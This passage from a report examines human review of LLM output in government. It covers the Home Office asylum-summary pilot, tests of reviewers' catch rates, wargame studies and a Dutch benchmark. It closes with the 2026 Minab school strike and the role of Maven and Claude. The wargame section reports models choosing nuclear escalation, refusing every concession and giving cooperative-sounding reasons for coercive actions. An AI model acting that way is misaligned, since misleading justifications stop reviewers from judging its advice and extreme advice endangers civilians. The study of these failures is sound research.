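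Those specialists found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or had something missing. The Home Office took these out of the pilot and handled the cases in the usual way. This was right for the claimants, but it meant that no official was given a summary known to be faulty, so the pilot measured only how officials work with summaries that have passed an expert check. If the Home Office later drops the check, officials would receive about 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000 cases. At the catch rates of the invented benefit office in the first section, officials who catch 60% would miss 36 of these, and officials who catch 40% would miss 54.

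The Home Office also sampled decisions from both groups and found that similar proportions passed its ordinary quality check. It concluded that neither tool had affected the quality of decisions. The report does not give the sample size, and a small sample could easily miss a modest increase in errors. There was also less reason to expect an increase because the worst summaries had already been removed.

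The weakest test was the one for over-reliance. The Home Office asked 11 users of the summaries about it in interviews, and none felt that a summary had influenced their decision. These answers are weak evidence, because someone who knew that a summary had misled them would have corrected the decision. More usefully, 23% of the 26 people who answered the survey after the first phase, or about six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. Some officials also complained in interviews that the summaries did not show where in the transcript the information came from, which slowed them down.

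The department expanded the search tool without waiting for a larger trial. In November 2025, the Home Office minister Alex Norris told Parliament in a written answer titled *Asylum* (Norris, 2025) that all asylum decision-makers could already use the search tool and that a full roll-out of the summaries was planned for the new year. When an MP asked about the merits of AI in asylum claims in March 2026, Norris again cited the figures of 23 and 37 minutes in another answer titled *Asylum* (Norris, 2026).

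### How to measure a catch rate

No published trial appears to have measured how often government staff catch errors in an LLM's drafts under a real deadline. The planted-error test described in the first section could measure this. The planted errors should be kinds the model really makes, such as an invented fact, a misread rule or a missing document, and the files that contain them should be unmarked. The agency should count catches separately for each kind of error and repeat the test with a heavier caseload.

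The separate counts matter because a single average could hide the most dangerous failures. For example, reviewers might catch nearly every wrong date, which they can see on the page, but almost no missing documents.

The main practical difficulty is planting enough errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could be from about 40% to 80%. With 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. To reliably tell a 60% catch rate from a 40% one, an agency would need nearly 100 planted errors at each caseload, and more if a few reviewers handle most of them. At one planted error in every 20 files, that is about 2,000 files per caseload, or five full rounds of work for an office that handles 400 at a time.

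Planting more errors per file would make a trial quicker but its results misleading. Lyell and Coiera's (2016) review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when the machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer whose model is right 95% of the time has less reason to stay alert than one who meets an error every few files. The advice in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time, which is another reason to expect lower catch rates in a real office.

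Old files have a weakness too, because staff may recognise a closed case from its dates. Adding errors to drafts for live cases is more realistic, but it delays real claims and could do serious harm if an error were missed. For military targeting, only exercises would be acceptable.

An agency that doesn't want to plant errors can have a second team reread a sample of the signed decisions without seeing the model's drafts. This finds errors the model actually made, but it is slow because most signed decisions are correct. In the invented office, eight of the 388 drafts that reviewers signed unchanged contained an error, so the second team would read about 49 files for each one it found. The Home Office has a quicker option, because its specialists have already identified a set of faulty summaries that it could give to officials in a training exercise on closed claims.

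### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-supported remedy is to have people make their own judgement before they see the machine's. Swaroop and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Buçinca and others in which this reduced over-reliance, and in their own study the harm under time pressure came from showing the advice first. One drawback is that people who have already worked hard on an answer may pay too little attention to good advice. In another experiment that Swaroop and colleagues cite, time pressure sometimes increased and sometimes decreased reliance on advice that came after a first answer, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. The remedy is also incomplete, since everyone in the aircraft experiments answered first and many still switched to the wrong answer.

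Requiring officials to make a first judgement before they see the output is a bigger problem with language models. Guessing whether an aircraft is hostile before seeing an algorithm's assessment takes a few seconds. But an asylum official has to read the transcript to form a view of a claim before reading the summary, and the summary then saves her almost no time. An agency could require a first judgement for a random sample of files, or only for refusals. It could also require one wherever an official already knows the case, as an asylum official may if she conducted the interview herself.

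There is much less evidence for forced delay. The studies of human review discussed here did not test a compulsory pause before approval. In one experiment cited by Swaroop and colleagues, giving people more time made them less likely to go along with the AI and more likely to use their own knowledge. But in a study of clinical text labelling, people spent longer on the items the AI got wrong and were still less accurate on those items than on the rest. A delay gives officials time to check but doesn't make them do it, and an official with other files waiting may work on one of those instead.

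Links from each statement to its source should make checking faster, and the complaints in the asylum pilot suggest officials want them. The Home Office's search tool gives references and requires officials to open the full policy document. But the Home Office did not compare versions with and without links, so the pilots don't show whether links help people catch errors. Links could even do harm. In research cited by Mitchell and colleagues, people took the mere presence of citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate. Links also don't help reveal omissions, because a summary can't link to a passage it left out.

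Another approach is to show advice only where the AI is more likely to be right than the person. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Noti and Chen in which this improved people's predictions of whether defendants would reoffend. The approach requires a good estimate of when the AI is wrong, which is easier to get for a risk score than for a long summary. People also relied more on the advice when they saw it less often. In the alien experiment, this side effect appeared only among people without time pressure, perhaps because those under pressure already relied heavily on the AI.

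## Tests of the models before and during use

Testing a model without any officials involved can show an agency where the model tends to fail, so that the agency can tell its reviewers where to look hardest. Such tests take few resources to repeat, but a score only measures how the model did on the tasks and wording that the testers chose, and the agency will use the model on other tasks. The difference between testing and actual use is especially large for military advice, because nobody can test a model's advice repeatedly in real wars.

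### How a crisis simulation works

Researchers test models in wargames. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight instances of the same model each make military and foreign policy decisions for an invented country with its own history and aims. Each game lasted 14 turns, and each turn represented one day. Games started with no earlier incident, after one country had invaded a neighbour, or after one had launched a cyberattack. In the prompt, the researchers told the model that its actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

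On each turn, the model wrote its private reasoning and then chose up to three actions from a list of 27. It could also send messages. The actions ranged from trade negotiations to a full nuclear attack. A second model described the consequences, which went into the next day's prompt. Some games divide the actions more finely. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), a model playing the United States in a Taiwan crisis can cut semiconductor technology exports to China by 10%, by 50% or completely, and an instructor has graded the severity of each option.

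To measure escalation, Rivera and colleagues gave each kind of action a number of points:

| Kind of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

The points follow the formula 2ˣ − 4, where x runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear escalation. A country that makes one peaceful gesture, one show of force and one violent attack in a day scores −2 + 4 + 28 = 30. Under these weights, which are a matter of judgement, 30 peaceful gestures cancel out one nuclear strike. The model is never shown the points.

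### What the 2024 studies found

All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. GPT-3.5 had the highest average escalation score in the neutral scenario (20.9) and took about 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear escalation in about 7% of its actions.

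An agency using average scores to choose the safest model would have picked Llama-2-Chat, which scored lowest in the neutral scenario (4.4, against 9.8 for GPT-4). But Llama-2-Chat took violent or nuclear actions in nearly 3% of cases, while GPT-4 took none. Llama-2-Chat's average was low partly because it took only about a third as many actions.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models simulated such teams in the same game. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon do the targeting.

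The game had no correct answer, so the comparison shows how far the models differ from experts, not whether their advice is worse. Two other results are more worrying for an agency. Telling the simulated players that they were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their decisions. GPT-3.5 also fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. This may be because the first priority was to protect American lives, but an officer writing such a briefing would probably not expect that effect.

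These models are now obsolete. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and others found in 2025 similar escalation in 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5, but developers have since replaced those too.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model:

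1. assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement;
2. predicted the opponent's next move;
3. announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words without numbers. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and told only the side whose choice it had changed.

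At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the 21 games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's slightly less extreme choices to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

The most relevant result for urgent decisions is how GPT-5.2 behaved in its eight games with a deadline:

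| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest escalation (maximum 1,000) | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

GPT-5.2 would have seemed restrained, perhaps too restrained, if it had been tested only in the games without deadlines. Claude's median was about 850 in both kinds of game, so a deadline does not affect all models alike. Payne concludes that safety tests should vary the time limit as well as the scenario. He concedes that he cannot fully isolate the effect of the deadline, because the games with deadlines had different stories, such as a regime fighting for its survival. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, and an agency could run this test with its own prompts in an afternoon.

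### Does a game predict advice to officials?

The rules of Payne's game favour escalation. The side that takes the more extreme action generally gains territory, and a side that gets far enough ahead wins outright. Models can see the results of earlier turns, so a model playing to win has good reason to escalate and little reason to concede, whereas in a real crisis a concession can end the danger for both sides. Payne suggests that the models may have made no concessions because of their training or a fear of losing their reputation, but the rules could explain much of this behaviour.

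Wargames may also encourage escalation whether people or models play them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by Emery that abstract, computer-assisted games lead to more nuclear use because they hide the death and suffering war causes. Small changes in presentation also affect the results. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game about control of Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the scenario was framed around coercion. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's games were all in English and asks whether models would be more restrained in another language.

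Most importantly, the models in Payne's games make the decisions, while a military planner is more likely to ask a model for a summary or a list of options. A model could choose a nuclear strike when told to lead a country and still write a commander a balanced paper on the options. Another model might never choose violence in a game but leave the peaceful option out of a list.

The games are still good evidence that a model can give extreme advice, though poor evidence of how often it would do so in a headquarters. The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because Payne's three models behaved very differently under the same instructions. Rivera and colleagues add that real users will also give models goals and background, as the games do. If a model's advice changes with the framing, that is also a reason to be careful, because an officer in a hurry will not try several wordings of a question.

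The tests also show that a model's explanation can mislead. GPT-5.2 called one campaign of nuclear strikes "controlled" and "strictly limited". In the Greenland game, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave cooperative-sounding reasons for coercive actions in the same round. A reviewer who read only the reasons could approve an action much more aggressive than they suggest.

### A benchmark for Dutch government work

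Tests for office work are easier to design, because many questions have a right answer. Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, tested 31 models in Dutch for the City of Amsterdam. They chose what to measure after consulting nine of the city's experts, interviewing 18 staff and surveying 429 users of its internal chatbot. They measured social bias, cost, energy use, openness about training data, and how well each model simplifies and summarises text, along with two qualities that are easy to confuse:

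- **Factuality** is how well a model answers general knowledge and reasoning questions. The test used three sets of 100 questions, machine-translated from English.
- **Honesty** is the share of prompts on which a model admits that it cannot or should not answer. The 530 Dutch prompts included questions with false premises or too little information, and three other LLMs marked the answers after the researchers had compared such marking with human judgements.

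The experts asked for the second measure because they would rather have a model admit that it doesn't know than give a fluent but unreliable answer. The two measures often disagreed:

| Model | Factuality (1–5) | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 14% |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 4 | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 43% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3 | 41% |

GPT-5 had the highest raw factuality score of the models and the lowest honesty score. Samson and colleagues suggest that developers now train models to seem helpful, which rewards confident answers. A model that admits a document is missing is very useful to an official with a few minutes per file, who then knows where to look. However, the researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum, so GPT-5 might do better with the settings an agency would use.

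No model was best at everything. Better models generally cost more, but more expensive models were not less biased. Mistral Small did almost as well as GPT-4o on honesty at about a tenth of the cost.

The summarising test is the closest to casework and probably the least useful. Of the 30 models with a result, 21 got the top mark, including some with the lowest mark for factuality, while GPT-5 got two out of five. The test used translated news articles and measured how closely each summary resembled a reference summary, so a summary can do well and still leave out the most important sentence. The benchmark also does not test how well models search an agency's own documents. Samson and colleagues recommend using the benchmark to draw up a shortlist of models, which an agency should then test on its own tasks.

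### Why 97% accuracy can mislead

Suppose a benefits office tests a summary tool on 1,000 closed files and finds 970 summaries right. In most files the outcome depends on routine facts, such as income and household size, but in 50 it depends on something unusual, such as a doctor's letter on page 40 explaining why the claimant missed an interview.

| | Files | Wrong summaries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
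| Routine facts decide | 950 | 5 | 99.5% |
| A rare fact decides | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All files | 1,000 | 30 | 97% |

The tool is right 97% of the time overall, but only about half the time when a rare fact decides the case, which is when a claimant most needs someone to read the file. A smaller test would probably miss this, because a random sample of 100 files would contain only about three errors and five files with a rare deciding fact. The office would do better to collect 100 files with a rare deciding fact, of which the tool would get about 50 wrong.

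The office should report that result separately instead of adding it to the average. It is hard to know which rare facts to look for. Past appeals are a good place to start, because they show which facts changed the outcome, but they leave out claimants who never appealed.

### Monitoring by capability

Some errors are so rare that an office may not see enough of them to find a pattern, even after months of use. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose a partial solution for hospitals. They would monitor each capability of a model, such as summarising or translating, across all the tasks that use it, instead of each task separately.

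In one hypothetical example, a hospital uses the same model in three tools, which summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and prepare discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report that information is missing from each tool's output, but there are too few reports about any one tool to show a trend. When the hospital combines the reports, it finds that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It then shortens the input for all three tools, including any that had not yet caused harm.

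Government could use the same method. One department's model might summarise benefit claims, appeals and complaints, and the longest files in all three are probably the most complicated cases. Kellogg and colleagues propose having a second LLM screen the outputs and people review the ones it flags. This would make frequent checks practical, but the second model could miss the same things as the first, so staff would also need to read some outputs it had not flagged.

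If a model misreads a rule that applies to only one benefit, pooling its errors with those from other tasks makes the problem harder to notice. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. They do not report a trial of their method, so its advantages are still hypothetical.

### Who does the testing

The US military has tested LLMs for planning since at least 2023. That year, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing five of them in a simulated conflict, according to Rivera and colleagues. The Pentagon's main independent tester is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to about 45. He said that the office duplicated other work and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

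Testing continues despite the cut because the armed services run their own tests. But a service is a less independent judge of a system it asked for, and language models take more work to test than most equipment because developers replace them so often. The Senate's draft defence bill would give the smaller office more duties.

The Pentagon's AI office has also tested models for medical work. In January 2025 it announced that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts had looked for faults in three LLMs that summarised clinical notes or answered medical questions. They found over 800 possible weaknesses. This helps show what can go wrong, but calculating an error rate would require counting the good answers too.

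The United States and Britain also have national institutes that test AI, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute. In late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. The tests mainly covered dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A model could pass them all and still leave a doctor's letter out of a case summary. The Home Office found that 9% of its asylum summaries were faulty. That finding is much more useful to a department handling claims, because it comes from the Home Office's own files.

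### Testing again after an update

Any of these results can become outdated when the developer changes the model, and Kellogg and colleagues warn that users may not always know when this happens. An agency can keep a fixed set of test files, including the rare cases, and run it on every new version. It should run each file several times because the model's answers vary.

A test of a new version should also compare its results with the old version's file by file. Suppose each version gets 30 of 1,000 files wrong, but only 10 of those files are the same for both. Both versions are 97% accurate, but the new one gets 20 files wrong that the old one got right.

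The Pentagon can keep an approved version of Claude in place while it tests the next, because Anthropic cannot alter a model that is already installed. An office that uses a commercial chatbot over the internet may not have that option. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the office may first learn of it from a different result on its test files. It therefore needs to run those files on a schedule, and more often when a backlog leaves its reviewers less time to catch mistakes.

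## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 US air campaign against Iran

The fullest public evidence of how officers use a model's output in a real war comes from the air campaign that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. The US military used the Maven Smart System to help choose targets. On the first morning, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media give 168 children and 14 adults.

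The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so the source of each claim about the strike matters a great deal. Official statements put the government on record but may be self-serving. Named experts risk their reputations but seldom have inside knowledge. An unnamed official may know exactly what happened, but outsiders cannot check the official's account or motive.

### From intelligence to strike

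Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a legal analysis of the strike, sets out the six phases of the US targeting cycle:

1. The commander sets objectives and guidance.
2. Analysts and targeting officers develop and prioritise targets.
3. Planners work out which weapons and forces could do the job.
4. The commander decides what to strike and assigns forces.
5. Units plan the missions and carry them out.
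6. Analysts assess the results.

The Minab error probably occurred in the second phase, according to the same analysis. In that phase, officers rely on a database of thousands of potential targets kept by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Each target has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its record current, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). An unnamed source told the paper that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, was probably responsible for the Minab record.

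An unnamed former senior defence official told the Post that a person nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers who said that reviewers would normally look at a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Nobody has said publicly who approved the school as a target.

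Target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. US doctrine leaves it optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. A former senior intelligence official told the *Times* that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

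Skipping this step would leave a large gap, because the later approvals mostly take the record as given. A lawyer who asks whether a naval base is a lawful target will conclude that it is, even if the building is no longer part of one. Just Security makes the same point about the legal review at Minab.

Sources disagree on how optional vetting is. The former official cited by the Post said that all targets require vetting and sign-off, and Just Security reads the doctrine as requiring current data and a review of all available intelligence. The doctrine may require sound intelligence but let commanders decide whether to use the formal procedure for checking it. The legal duty to verify targets applies whatever the doctrine says about vetting.

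### What Maven reportedly did

Officials have confirmed that the military used Maven in Iran, but they have said more about how it helped plan strikes than how it helped choose targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described Maven's role at a Palantir conference on March 12. Press accounts, including those collected in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, go further than officials have.

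| Task | Maven's reported part | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering intelligence | Combined radar, satellite, drone and other data in one picture | Stanley (official) |
| Proposing and locating targets | Suggested targets and gave precise coordinates | The Washington Post (unnamed sources) |
| Ranking targets | Put them in order of importance | The Washington Post (unnamed sources) |
| Planning strikes | Identified the best-placed unit and proposed routes and munitions | Stanley (official) |
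| Checking legality | Assessed the legal grounds for a strike | *The Guardian*, relayed by The Decoder (press report) |
| Approving strikes | None, because people make the final decisions | Adm. Brad Cooper, head of Centcom (official) |
| Assessing results | Evaluated strikes afterwards | The Washington Post (unnamed sources) |

Anonymous sources are therefore the basis for the claims that Maven proposed, located and ranked targets, which are the claims that matter most when a target is wrongly chosen. Cooper said on the record that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but his statement does not address the quality of those decisions.

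The language model's role is even less clear. The LLM inside Maven was Claude, which the military kept using after the ban on Anthropic's products. The Post's sources credited the combination of Maven and Claude with turning weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) goes further and describes Claude as ranking targets and drafting a legal justification for each strike. No official has confirmed on the record that Claude did these tasks, and Maven's other software could have done some of them.

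Some of the speed comes from using fewer people. The Decoder cites a Georgetown University study which found that, before this campaign, a team of 20 in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do work that had previously taken 2,000 staff. If those 20 also had to check the output, each would have to check what 100 people used to produce. David Leslie, an ethics professor at Queen Mary University of London who has watched demonstrations of military AI, warned of "cognitive off-loading", in which people feel detached from a decision because a machine did the thinking. He was speaking generally and had no inside knowledge of this campaign.

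### One target every 86 seconds

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so they hit a target on average at least every 86 seconds. This figure is the pace of the strikes. It would equal the review time only if one team had reviewed all the targets, one after another, during those same 24 hours. The formula from the first section (reviewers × minutes available ÷ cases) shows how much the answer depends on staffing and preparation. The staffing in this table is invented:

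| Who reviews 1,000 targets, and when | Time per target |
|---|---|
| One team, during the 24 hours of strikes | 86 seconds |
| Ten teams, during the 24 hours of strikes | 14 minutes |
| 50 teams, eight hours a day for two weeks beforehand | 5.6 hours |

Much of the work came beforehand. The Israeli military says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building their target lists. The lists also contained thousands of targets, so the average may have been only an hour or two per target, though a self-promoting official statement is a poor basis for this estimate.

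The pace on the first day is even less informative about the school. The missiles struck at about 10:45 a.m. local time, around an hour after the bombing began, so officers had almost certainly approved the target before the war. Former military leaders told Albergotti that the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, which planners select in advance, rather than a moving target that appears during the fighting.

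The relevant time pressure therefore came in the weeks before February 28, when planners added hundreds of locations to the target list. It is unclear whether the school was among them. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg, according to Hindustan Times, that the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets.

Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, including assessing whether each target fitted the operation's aims. A building may fit those aims according to its record but have since become a school, so the time saved does not show how long anyone spent checking the records.

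### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building used to belong to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Nobody in Washington needed secret intelligence to learn that this had changed, because satellite pictures showed the new walls and the school had its own website. The error nevertheless survived for about a decade:

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall and separate entrances divide the school from the base | Satellite imagery |
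| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth | Satellite imagery |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database | *Los Angeles Times* investigation |
| After 2019 | Reviewers keep confirming the school as a military target | Senator's letter, citing press reports |
| 2025 | The Pentagon ends its programme to reduce civilian harm | ProPublica investigation |
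| Before the strike | Commanders bypass warnings to re-verify old intelligence | CNN (three unnamed sources) |
| February 28, 2026 | Missiles hit the school | Video, missile fragments and unnamed officials |

The analyst's correct observation in 2019 could have sat in one system while officers worked from another, because at least two intelligence databases have no connection to the one the military uses to develop targets. The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

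The Decoder reports that reviewers looked at the building several times after 2019 without correcting the record. A letter to the defence secretary published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) includes the complaint that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". Repeated review can make a record look more reliable than it is, because approvals after the first add little if every reviewer starts from the same database entry.

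The imagery was seven years old, according to *The New York Times* as relayed by The Decoder. If so, it dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the walls and the play area, so its age is probably not the whole explanation. Somebody still had to compare it with earlier pictures, or at least ask whether the building looked like part of a base. Albergotti similarly argues that reviewers who did not compare current photographs with older ones had little reason to doubt the classification.

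In July, CNN reported that commanders had received warnings about intelligence before the strike on a school in Minab. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three unnamed sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence. The sources said that senior officers ignored repeated warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. Common Dreams describes the same report as saying that the officers received messages about the intelligence behind the target list.

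This is a serious accusation, but a warning that a record is old does not identify a building as a school. If most records carried the same warning, it would have been little help to officers deciding which ones to check first. That would not excuse ignoring it, since the campaign's planners could have started with the fixed sites near homes and roads. The failure would then be one of planning as well as individual carelessness.

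### The people who were no longer there

The Pentagon began a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping civilians' locations before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025, months before the war, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year.

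Officials involved in the investigation said that nobody from a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site before the attack. Mehr News Agency's *اعتراف آمریکاییها به قتلعام کودکان میناب* reports that Bloomberg found Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one, though Mehr is an Iranian outlet with an obvious interest in the subject. If the figure is right, the cut would have drastically slowed review. One person spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would need 125 eight-hour days, instead of the 12 or 13 that ten people would need.

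A civilian-harm specialist might have caught the error at Minab, because such a specialist starts by asking who lives, works or studies near the target. An ordinary internet search would have answered that question. A second targeting officer with the same database entry would have been much less likely to search.

### From human error to reliance on AI

The first detailed accounts blamed people. On March 11, *The New York Times* reported a preliminary military finding that Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. A week later, Albergotti cited former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blamed humans rather than AI. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts and a simple search would have found the school.

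Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, reached a similar conclusion in Military Times, but said he had no inside knowledge. In April, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in Lawfare that the real problem was the Pentagon's "deeply flawed decision-making process", whether or not it included AI.

In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with faulty intelligence, old imagery, shortened preparation and staff cuts. According to Hindustan Times, the officials said that some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The staff reportedly treated the absence of a flag as a sign that the record was sound, which is automation bias in the wider sense.

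The early and later accounts are mostly compatible. The early ones are about the original error, which people made by failing to update the record years before anyone used Maven in Iran. The September account is about why nobody caught it. Albergotti may well be right that AI could have found the school, but the argument also shows how staff could come to assume that the AI they were using was already checking for such sites. Evidence that military AI reduces civilian harm in practice is scarce, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found none in data from Somalia.

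CNN's and Bloomberg's accounts are harder to reconcile. In CNN's, officers saw warnings about old intelligence and went ahead, while in Bloomberg's, staff saw no warning and assumed that none was needed. Both could be true if senior commanders received the alerts while more junior staff used a different part of the software. It is unclear from either account, as relayed, whether the alerts appeared in Maven itself. Better software could help staff who were waiting for a flag, but it would not stop commanders from dismissing one.

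Each group of sources also has reasons to favour its own version. People who planned the campaign may want to protect a tool they depend on. Officials under investigation may prefer to blame software rather than a decision to ignore warnings, and critics of the staff cuts may want to blame the cuts. The outdated record is the best-supported cause because nearly all these sources agree on it. The claim about over-reliance is plausible and comes from people close to the investigation, but it depends on unnamed officials describing an unpublished document.

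No public evidence shows that the LLM selected the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) notes that the reporting does not establish that any AI system independently decided to attack it. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Maven may still have passed the old entry along, given it coordinates or placed it high on the list. Just Security warns that software could have "laundered" an old mistake in this way by making it look like new analysis.

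### Palantir's reply and its new checks

Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, according to Hindustan Times. The company also said that no evidence pointed to an error by its software. Its first point, about how the contractor and the military divide the work, may well be accurate. If so, Centcom staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir never claimed it performed. That would be a failure of training and supervision as much as of software, but a company that sells a system for choosing targets could also reasonably have foreseen the misunderstanding.

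The company has since added tools that provide the kind of check staff reportedly thought they already had. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the tools re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The tools have already found some anomalies, according to Zee News. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Centcom has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

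These checks could help because comparing thousands of records with recent imagery and public maps is tedious work that people do badly in a hurry, and a false alarm takes only some analyst time. But a count of anomalies found does not show how many the tools missed. The Pentagon could measure that with a version of the planted-error test, using old records of sites known to have changed use, but it has published no such result. Military Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, an older figure that covers image recognition and not how well the new tools check records.

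The additions may also lead staff to check intelligence even less themselves, because they now have a good reason to expect Maven to catch outdated information, which they lacked before the strike. Civilians will be safer only if the tools catch more errors than the staff stop catching.

### The UN mission's finding

In September 2026, a UN-backed fact-finding mission reported to the Human Rights Council that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed war crimes in two February strikes. One hit the school, and the other dispersed tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, killing 22 people. According to Hindustan Times, the mission identified the offence as launching indiscriminate attacks. Its report is not binding, but courts could use it later. A White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party in the conflict to have committed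 war crimes.

Lawyers had earlier disagreed about the extent of legal responsibility. Just Security concluded that the failure to verify the target probably violated the law of armed conflict, but that an honest mistake would not be a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined. A charge of dereliction of duty under US military law seemed more realistic because it requires only negligence. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applied a lower standard for war crimes, counting reckless violations too.

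The Just Security analysis assumed that nobody had specifically warned the commanders about the misclassification. The alerts that CNN later reported concerned old intelligence in general, so they would not prove that anyone knew about the school. They could support a finding of recklessness if an officer understood that the records were unreliable and approved strikes based on them anyway. Over-reliance on Maven would instead suggest negligence, because a person who wrongly trusts a safeguard does not knowingly take the risk.

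It is also unclear whether anyone reviewed the later missiles after the first one landed. Just Security describes three successive strikes, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved pupils after the first. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawks hit the school. If the military had programmed all the missiles in advance, human review ended before the first one landed.

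### The unreleased Pentagon report

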